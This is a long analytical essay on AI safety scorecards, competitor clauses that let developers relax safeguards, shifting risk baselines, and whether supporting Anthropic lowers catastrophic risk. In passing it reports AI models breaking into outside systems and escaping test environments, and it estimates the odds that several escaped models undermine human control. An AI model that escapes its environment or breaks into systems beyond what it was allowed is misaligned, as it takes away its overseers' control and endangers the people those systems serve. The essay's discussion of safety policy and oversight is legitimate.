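The most damaging mistake is to assume that the top-ranked developer is safe, which is what critics of Anthropic's reputation worry about. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, while discussing reports that linked its technology to a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. The experts had not called the company safe, and they had criticised its "questionable military engagements". eWeek put it better, warning that the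 scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

### The case for comparing anyway

Defenders of scorecards can accept all of this and still point out that people can settle disagreements about comparisons. A disagreement about whether a company has a whistleblowing policy ends when someone finds the policy, but one about the probability of a catastrophe can go on for years. The Leverhulme Centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

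Defenders also think comparison gives companies a reason to improve. The Future of Life Institute says it wants reputational pressure to offset the commercial reward for putting profit ahead of safety. Companies do seem to care about their grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading developers had answered the institute's survey for the first time, and Meta rose in the ranking after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, ignored the one in 2026, so a poor grade may also persuade a company to stop cooperating.

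Legal pressure, as well as reputation, could explain the better documents. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, and a company facing a fine would have done much of this without a scorecard. Better documents also do not necessarily bind a company to anything. In December 2025 the institute credited xAI with quantitative thresholds, which its reviewers still want from Anthropic, but xAI had not specified what it would do if a model crossed them.

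Scorecards have done less to protect promises that are hard to keep. Anthropic had a C+ both before and after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The reviewers objected strongly, and one of them blamed Anthropic's retreat for weakening safety frameworks across the industry. But the pledge was only one part of one of the six domains, and Anthropic still had the best framework of the nine.

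The broad groupings are more trustworthy than the exact order. Google DeepMind scored 1.68 points more than Mistral, and someone choosing between job offers from the two would be right to give that some weight. The 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much weaker evidence, particularly for someone whose main concern is catastrophe.

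## How judging by competitors lowers the bar

Outsiders compare developers to choose between them. Developers also use comparisons to decide how strict their own safeguards should be. The second use is riskier, because a company that relaxes when its rival does gives other companies a reason to relax too. If they all do this, the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

### Choosing a baseline

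Companies usually estimate a model's marginal risk (the risk it adds) instead of its total, or absolute, risk, and the result depends heavily on the baseline they choose. Suppose a group that wants to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI and a 10% chance with a company's new model. Compared with no AI, the model adds 9 percentage points of risk. If the baseline includes competitors' models that already improve the group's chances, the company's estimate will be lower, even though the group's chance of succeeding with the new model is still 10%.

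| Baseline | Group's chance of success with it | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 9 percentage points |
| Models of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| The company's previous model | 5% | 5 points |
| A competitor's current model | 9% | 1 point |

All four estimates are correct. A company that uses the last one can call its model a negligible addition, even though the model makes the group ten times as likely to succeed as it would be without AI.

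The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That is reasonable if the existing tools are libraries and search engines, but less so if they include an AI model released last month. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. A baseline that includes available models rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous one.

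### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations for the Centre for the Governance of AI. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measured risk against competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then required it to consult governments. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a much broader clause, which it kept in version 2.2, published in May 2025. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious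 risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast that a rival would soon pass a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gained a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of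 the clause.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allowed weaker security for models no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its danger threshold. It treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon referred more loosely to the tools already available, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models, which anyone can download.

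Apart from Anthropic's emergency exception, all of these references appeared between October 2024 and April 2025. Several of the companies were publishing their first frameworks, which they had promised to do before a summit in Paris in February 2025, so the timing doesn't show that the companies copied each other.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still lists other companies' public models among the things to consider when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, but it does not list them for releases that carry a risk of misalignment. For security, Google may still accept whatever matches the protection on similar models elsewhere. A rival's release can't move Google's misuse thresholds, because Google measures them against a world without generative AI, but it can change how strictly Google responds once its own model crosses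 one.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of this version by a staff member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed a higher security standard for models open to misuse. It also found that the framework relies on internal judgement and doesn't explain who can block a release. This matters for competitor clauses because the people making the comparison work for the company that benefits from a lenient answer.

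In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's Astra model. Anthropic replaced its own policy in February 2026 and made more of it depend on competitors.

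### What a company has to establish first

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that once a rival has released a dangerous model, relaxing their own safeguards adds little risk. A company has to establish three things to know this, and Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the frameworks of how it would do so.

A company that judges itself against a rival has to know how capable the rival's model is. Companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which may use different methods or exaggerate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so companies can make better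 comparisons when they cooperate.

The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't find all of them by questioning the model. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Companies don't seem to have rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's accurately.

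Finally, the company has to know that relaxing its safeguards would not raise the total risk by much. It needs a limit on the added risk and a way to work out which safeguards it could relax without exceeding that limit.

If a company has an 80% chance of being right about each of these three judgments, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. If it wrongly thinks a rival is careful, it only keeps safeguards it could have dropped, but if it wrongly thinks a rival is reckless, it removes protection that people needed. Competitive pressure makes the second mistake more tempting.

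### Why the claim fails differently for each danger

The claim that relaxing safeguards adds no risk is most plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can already get full help from one developer's model, a refusal from another developer's model may not stop them. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and technical skill, while a famous chatbot needs neither. The claim also assumes that two models are no more useful together than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

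Accidents are different because their number depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million unless a safeguard prevents it. If a company with 300 million users drops that safeguard because a rival has none, about 300 people get the harmful advice, in addition to the rival's users who were already at risk.

The claim is least plausible for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and for five models it is 4.9%. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the risks probably overlap, which would make the total smaller. But several escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. Under its framework, Google sensibly takes rivals' models into account when accepting misuse risk from a release, but not when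 accepting misalignment risk.

### How small additions grow

Suppose five developers each accept a new model if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. The total starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, HSE's upper limit for the public. Each developer releases two models a year, and every release uses the full allowance. The total is 2.6 times its starting level after one year, 6.7 times after two years, and 117 times after five, or about 1.2% a year. Before each release, the developer could truthfully say that it was adding little to a risk that came mostly from other companies.

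The moving baseline causes this growth. If each developer had to measure from the original level and keep all its additions together below a tenth of it, the total could never exceed 1.5 in 10,000. Some releases would replace older models or add little danger, so the total would grow more slowly than in the example. But a rule that limits only the size of each step doesn't limit the number of steps. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a company can also reduce the marginal risk of each release by splitting the same progress into smaller releases. Under the rule above, a developer could not make one release that raised the total by 21%, but it could make two that raised it by 10% each.

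The same essay argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. Dividing a risk of extinction by three or ten would hardly make it acceptable. A commenter replied with a case in which each share is far smaller. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough to prevent disaster, and that developer's success or failure decides the outcome for everybody. The total risk of disaster is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

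Each of the three developers can make this calculation about itself. Their marginal contributions sum to 8.64 points, and no developer's calculation includes the other 80.64. Each is right that withdrawing alone would achieve little, but all three could prevent the whole danger by withdrawing together. The author accepted that the original estimate was too simple, and the commenter agreed that calculating marginal risk this way ignores the possibility of coordination.

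Courts have faced the same problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions hold every mine liable, because otherwise none would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause.

### One defector or many small steps

Standards can fall suddenly or gradually. A sudden fall starts when one company releases a very capable model with almost no safeguards. The release could meet the conditions for relaxing safeguards in several rivals' frameworks at once, so companies that had each planned to stay strict would relax within a few weeks. This would at least be visible. OpenAI has promised to announce such a change, and a government could respond to the company that released the model. A company that relaxed its safeguards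 would also face a legal risk, because it would struggle to convince a court that a harm it had once guarded against was unforeseeable.

Williams and colleagues call the gradual form a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each company accepts small increases in risk that look reasonable beside what the others have already done, so risk rises without any company defecting. The public has no single decision to object to, and no regulator adds up the increases. The Frontier Model Forum has itself warned that the industry's use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

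The gradual form is probably more dangerous, because a sudden collapse invites a response. Neither form is an established trend. Commercial pressure could have led developers to weaken their pause pledges even without a competitor clause, and some standards have risen, including Google's security standard for misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found only that comparisons with competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards". It also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which could let a company relax its standards without invoking a competitor clause.

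### Observers' baselines move too

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a version of this problem, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and it takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. Each generation's measurements may be accurate, but the profession gradually gets used to the disappearance of species and aims for recoveries that are too small. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s when bluefin tuna got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

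The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how the same people can change their own standards. Her 1996 book examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a booster rocket seal failed in cold weather, killing all seven crew. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals, though the design did not allow for such damage. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and treated the decision as a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules while their idea of an acceptable flaw expanded, and she rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

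Both things could happen to people who watch AI developers. A researcher who enters the field in 2027 may think it normal that no leading company firmly promises to pause, just as Pauly's younger scientists thought small fish stocks were normal. Someone who has investigated several models that broke out of test environments may start to treat the next one as routine. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack does not fit Vaughan's pattern, though. The company tightened its safeguards, and the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). How companies react to incidents that do not make headlines will be a better test of whether they follow that pattern.

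Critics of Anthropic also argue that if people keep calling the best AI company responsible, they may begin to define responsibility by what that company does, even if its practices would be unacceptable in any other dangerous industry. They are right about praise that only compares a company with its competitors, because a company can remain the safest developer while its safeguards get worse, as long as its rivals' safeguards get worse too.

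Observers can avoid this by using a baseline that developers can't move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* compares AI companies with mature fields, where the possible catastrophes are much smaller and the systems can't actively subvert a safety assessment. It concludes that the companies fail to meet those fields' basic expectations. The written grading scales in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* give some of the same protection, unless someone rewrites them to fit companies' current practices. Observers can also record companies' promises and compare each company with its own earlier policy, much as Pauly used old fishermen's stories.

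### Why a company might compare itself anyway

Some safeguards protect people only if every developer adopts them, as Google argues in its framework. There is little point in spending heavily to protect a model from thieves if anyone can legally download one just as dangerous. The European Union's Code of Practice appears to allow this reasoning for security when companies compare themselves with open models, although Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the same applies to other safety measures. Google recommends very strong security for a model that could replace any of its own AI research teams, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

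A careful company may also spend months on protection that attackers can avoid by using another product, and lose customers to that product without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues think such protection can cost less than it seems to, because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff and prepares a company for later regulation.

Comparisons are also easier to make than estimates of total risk, and they have some precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may think that one more adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, unlike AI companies.

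These arguments support taking competitors into account, but not letting the least careful one set the standard. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is an attempt to prevent that, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents it as one of several checks on the clause. It is a weak check by itself, because OpenAI could keep the promise while lowering its safeguards to just above the least careful rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could reduce its own to 60 and keep its promise, although successful attempts on its model would rise from 1 in 100 to 40 in 100. If another rival then released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped only 20, OpenAI could go down to 30.

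OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule out most of this. It is the more important protection, but it depends on the company's own estimate of that risk, which it can't measure well.

The French rail industry uses a relative standard that prevents safety from declining. Under the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An operator can't justify a dangerous train by pointing to a worse one elsewhere, and any real improvement raises the standard for the next train. "Globally" means that a weaker part is acceptable if a stronger one makes up for it.

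Applied to AI, the rule would require a new model, with its safeguards, to be at least as safe as the best-protected comparable model, so a rival's carelessness would not matter. But railways could start from a long record of fairly safe operation, whereas even the best-protected AI model may be too dangerous, and the rule would accept a new model that was just as dangerous. The total risk could also rise even if every developer followed the rule, because a new AI model usually joins its competitors' models on the market, while a new train usually replaces an old one.

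## Estimating what support for the most cautious developer changes

Anthropic's supporters expect their work and money to take the place of a more careless company's, while its critics expect this support to add one more fast competitor to the race. Either side could be right about a particular engineer or customer, and nobody has measured the average effect.

### Six things to estimate

Whether support for the most careful developer lowers the total risk of catastrophe depends on:

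- how much less likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe than its rivals' systems
- how far the support raises its chance of building the most dangerous systems first
- how much the support speeds up the whole field, leaving less time for alignment research
- how far its example changes its competitors' behaviour, for better or worse
- what it gains in safety research and political influence
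- how much false reassurance its reputation gives to the public, to legislators and to people who might otherwise have opposed it

Anthropic has a real safety advantage in what outsiders can see, such as governance and published policies, but its advantage is much less clear in what matters most. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ for existential safety, and models from both companies broke into outside systems in 2026. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic's systems being half as likely as OpenAI's to cause a catastrophe, or almost exactly as likely.

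Most supporters have little effect on which developer leads. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million in May 2021. A $10,000 investment would have been about 1 part in 12,000 of that round, but only about 1 part in 8 million of the November 2026 share offering. A leading researcher or a government contract can still make a noticeable difference.

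One of Anthropic's early investors has argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded the company without him. If so, his investment did little harm, and little good apart from the profits he can now give away.

### How much Anthropic speeds up the field

Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field. The direct effect is at most roughly as long as the company's lead. If the leader vanished and the next company was four months behind, the most capable models would arrive about four months later. Amodei described Anthropic's lead in early 2026 as several months, and OpenAI had roughly caught up by mid-November, so the direct effect is probably months rather than years.

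The indirect effects could be larger, because a successful product persuades other companies and their investors to spend more. Critics trace this effect to before Anthropic existed, when Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models whose success drew other companies towards much larger ones. They think his team scaled up these models sooner than anyone else would have, because it believed a lead would leave time for safety work. In 2022 Anthropic held back a chatbot of its own, but OpenAI started the rush within months by releasing ChatGPT. A company's decision to push ahead or hold back may therefore change the field's pace much less when a rival is ready to move.

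Customers pay for some of the acceleration. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Revenue from Claude more than covers the cost of serving it, so part of a subscription is left over for building the next model.

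Some of this spending takes resources from rivals instead of adding to the total, because advanced chips are scarce. In the interview *Dylan Patel*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discussed how Anthropic and OpenAI could come to control most of the world's usable computing power by outbidding everyone else. A chip that Anthropic buys this year is one that xAI or Meta can't use. But the losing bidder might be a university, in which case the purchase doesn't improve safety. The displacement weakens over several years because Anthropic's chip contracts total about $800 billion, and orders of that size pay for suppliers to expand.

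### The race to the top as Amodei states it

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry, compared with a world without that company. His November 2026 essay describes several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

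His main evidence is recruitment. He says that when a few recruits tell the companies they turned down that a certain practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and nobody directs it.

This account is plausible, but it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and he does not name the practices or companies. Zvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a practice because they think they should, leading a rival to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

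Amodei calls the conflict between leading and accelerating "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but it also makes everyone go faster. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So the benefit of being first is only the extra influence, which supporters have to weigh against the extra speed. Amodei doesn't estimate either. He points to Anthropic's record, and in November the company took some voluntary first steps towards the slower pace he wants for the industry.

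### What competitors copied

The safety framework is the best-known practice that developers may have copied from a more cautious competitor. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also pushing developers to publish such documents. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. Anthropic probably made it easier for the others to agree by showing what such a document could look like, but it is unclear whether they would have written one without that example.

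Embedded evaluators are a clearer case because the idea was specific and a rival adopted it quickly. These are outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to that of its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed later that month, recommended similar steps. But OpenAI had just been through an embarrassing summer of break-ins and had its own reasons to invite inspectors.

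The practice that spread was also weaker than promised. Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI allows "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. In his reply to Amodei's essay, he wrote that the companies, including Anthropic, are not giving the full employee-like access they had promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. Partial access is still better than none, and OpenAI's adoption of it is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's example can change what a direct competitor does within weeks.

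Competitors have been slower to copy practices that lose sales. Amodei says, in a statement Zvi reprints, that Anthropic is still the only frontier developer he knows of that refuses to sell to companies under Chinese government control, including those that buy through third countries. Some rivals have responded to Anthropic's biology filters by advertising looser ones of their own, the opposite of the intended effect. Zvi notes that OpenAI stopped supporting chip export controls while Anthropic continued to.

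Anthropic's willingness to take political risks has not spread to other developers either. In May 2025 Anthropic lobbied Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). This annoyed White House officials at a time when most technology executives were trying to win the administration's favour.

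Rivals have copied documents and limited access for inspectors, which require little sacrifice, but they have mostly not copied refusals to sell. The race to the top probably works for easy practices. If alignment is hard, the most important precautions, such as holding back a model for a year, will require large sacrifices, and there is hardly any evidence that one company's example can lead others to adopt them.

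A company that influences others can also lower their standards. Anthropic and three of its rivals have all weakened or dropped their pause pledges. If supporters credit Anthropic's example when rivals publish frameworks, they should accept that its retreat may also have weakened rivals' commitments to some extent. Commercial pressure could explain both the frameworks and the retreats, but then Anthropic deserves less credit for the frameworks.

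### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, an advocacy group. On 19 October 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's defence of its leaked draft bill still did not engage with the heart of the issue, and Amodei answered at length two days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. In Zvi's summary, Calvin was asking what Anthropic even is.

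Calvin listed nine things. Four are about speed: the computing deals, the spending on AI research, an in-house chip design team, and Claude "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two are about weaker rules: the scaling policy that dropped the pause promise and the separate compliance framework. The other three are the letter to Congress about the break-ins, the draft bill, and a comment, made after the companies signed the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

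Amodei stood by the two policy changes and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. He added that the first four were ordinary business and predated his September call to slow down. He can defend himself against the charge of hypocrisy this way, but not the charge of acceleration, because computing deals speed up the field whenever a company signs them. The comment about second place is also hard to reconcile with his footnote a month later.

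He then gave nine costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year. Besides the biology filters, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and the support for export controls, he named:

- its part in passing SB 53
- the four months in which it withheld its Mythos-class models from general release
- his June essay asking for government power to block models
- its public stance in the February clash with the defence department
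- its long reports on risk
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He believes these far outweigh Calvin's list.

The delay of Mythos is the strongest example. Anthropic gave up revenue and much of its lead, and companies used the time to fix their security before such models became widely available. The protection was temporary, because by October, as Constantin notes, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay applied to customers, but a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to speed up its own research.

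The February clash is harder to judge. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance, and the administration threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which could have lost it a great deal of business. The refusal was brave, but Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, reported that it also brought an outpouring of public support. The article also reported that a leaked memo, in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator, pushed officials towards carrying out the threat. Amodei apologised for the memo. Only part of the harm to Anthropic therefore came from its refusal.

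Lists like these can show that a company means what it says, but they are poor evidence of its net effect. Each author chose which items to include, items as different as a biology filter and a chip contract have no common unit, and what an act costs Anthropic doesn't measure how much it benefits others. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies could cost billions and barely change the risk of catastrophe, while one inexpensive technique that other developers adopt could change it a lot. To settle the dispute, either man would have to estimate what rivals would have done if Anthropic had acted differently.

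### Political influence and false reassurance

Anthropic's influence on legislation is one of the best reasons to support it, if the company uses that influence well. Its record is mixed. In 2025 it fought a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, but in 2026 its own draft bill would have overridden many of them.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill that members of Congress introduced in the summer of 2026. He concluded that Anthropic feared government power over itself more than it feared governments being too weak to control everyone. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Zvi quotes, gave a milder judgment, finding the draft much weaker on the power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency, but better on auditors' access to information. He added that someone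 who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse after February.

By November Amodei was writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. This was a clear improvement on the draft, and it followed weeks of public criticism from people who broadly wish the company well. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change, but it suggests that such criticism may be more useful than praise or silence from the same people.

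Critics of false reassurance count silence among its harms. Some argue that Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI because it is better at recruiting people who worry about extinction. Those people might otherwise have campaigned against the companies, and they tend to speak more softly once they have a salary and colleagues there. This is plausible but very hard to measure. Jacob Coxon is a counterexample, though he had to resign before speaking out.

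The worry about legislators has less support. In September, when Amodei announced his plan to slow the industry down, Congressman Ro Khanna replied the same day that it "doesn't go nearly far enough" and demanded a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Ted Lieu, another congressman, thanked Amodei and then asked him to certify that Anthropic could always turn its models off. Neither sounds reassured, but both were paying close attention, and false reassurance would mostly affect legislators who weren't.

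### Better than average and still harmful

Someone can think Anthropic is the best developer and still think each dollar it spends makes the future worse. In one online discussion, a participant asked others to score developers by their effect per dollar, with negative numbers for harm. A commenter guessed that if an average developer scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commenter thought that Anthropic intensifies competition, but that a superintelligence it controlled would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one anyone else controlled. Another participant also put every developer below zero and said their uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude.

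The numbers are guesses, but they are useful for seeing when support would help, which depends on where the money or labour would otherwise have gone. The table uses the two scores as given. The last row is based on the assumption that a dollar spent on independent safety research scores +50.

| Where the dollar would otherwise have gone | Effect of giving it to Anthropic instead |
|---|---|
| An average developer | +25 |
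| Half to an average developer, half outside AI | −25 |
| Outside AI altogether | −75 |
| Independent safety research | −125 |

Support becomes beneficial once each dollar given to Anthropic takes more than 75 cents away from average developers. A business that would buy an AI model anyway easily exceeds that threshold by choosing Claude over a rival's model. An investor who would otherwise have bought government bonds falls short of it, and an engineer who would otherwise have worked for a safety nonprofit falls further short.

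A strong enough race to the top would also change the sign of the estimate. Suppose rivals together spend four dollars for every dollar Anthropic spends. If Anthropic's existence made each of those four dollars 19% less harmful, the gain would be 76, just enough to outweigh its own −75. The improvement would have to be in the conduct that creates the risk, not only in documents. That looks ambitious, because rivals tend to copy only practices that require little of them.

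The figure could also be too generous. The commenter gave −75 as a median and put a significant probability, under half, on Anthropic being the worst developer, because its reputation might prevent good regulation. If there is a 30% chance that the true score is −150, and −75 is right otherwise, the average is −97.5, hardly better than an ordinary developer's score. A supporter who thinks the scores should be positive can use the same arithmetic but has to defend a different starting number, which depends heavily on the chance that alignment succeeds.

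### Paying for safety work without paying for growth

The same company does safety research and builds more capable models, and a supporter may want to help with only one of them. Defenders of Anthropic argue that support for both still helps safety more, because the world spends so little on it. One defender put global spending at about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. On those rough figures, a company that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capability spending by half a per cent.

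The argument fails if money is not what limits safety research, or if most of the research does not address systems more capable than people. It also assumes that the company splits its money evenly, which a company with $800 billion in chip contracts does not do.

Safety work can also help a company grow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research by Amodei and others and later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A job title with "safety" in it therefore doesn't settle which kind of support someone is giving. It helps to ask whether the company will publish the work, whether it would have paid for it anyway to make its product sell, and whether the work brings the next model closer. By these criteria, publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests or methods for detecting deception counts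 as support for safety more clearly than making Claude better at following instructions does.

Money is harder to direct than labour because customers and shareholders can't reserve their payments for alignment research. Donors can fund such research outside the companies, and legislators can pay for public testing or require evaluators.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, has made a narrower case for working inside a company. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he considers a developer that cares little about misalignment but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They can't delay a release or get much computing power, but they can introduce safeguards that require few resources and don't inconvenience their colleagues.

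Such people might do more good at a careless developer than at a careful one. Suppose that ten of them could cut a careless developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 18%. If the same ten joined a careful developer that already had hundreds of safety staff, they might cut its chance from 10% to 9.9%. They would then reduce the risk twenty times as much at the careless developer. Ten safety staff would also do little to speed up that developer's work or to make people think it was responsible.

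The figures are invented. The careless company might ignore the team or show it off to regulators, and cheap safeguards may do nothing against a system that is trying to get around them. The case is strongest for people who can tell when they are being ignored and are willing to leave and say so publicly. It doesn't apply to colleagues who would make the careless company's models more capable, or to customers and investors.

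## How the answer depends on the chance that alignment succeeds

It seems natural for people who expect alignment to succeed to support the most careful developer. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless should think that even a careful developer makes little difference, which is a reason for indifference rather than opposition. Opposing the developer makes sense for them only if doing so could lead to something better than any developer's attempt.

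A short calculation shows where the line between these positions falls. Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds, meaning that the first AI systems able to escape human control are aligned. The other inputs are invented, to see which of them change the answer.

### Measuring progress in odds

A 50% chance of success means odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. In general the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

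log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 1.65. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, athowes (2021) recommends thinking in log-odds when a small difference between two probabilities matters a great deal, because the scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. For example, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 67%.

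Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to hard engineering projects and called the result the "logistic success curve". Yudkowsky (2017), *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is a dialogue in which an investor asks a security expert to help a start-up whose boss doesn't take security seriously. The investor hopes that good advice will raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert answers that good advice multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to one, which is still a 0.0% chance of success. A project that starts at 15% is worth much more effort. By the same arithmetic, multiplying its odds by five would raise its chance to 47%.

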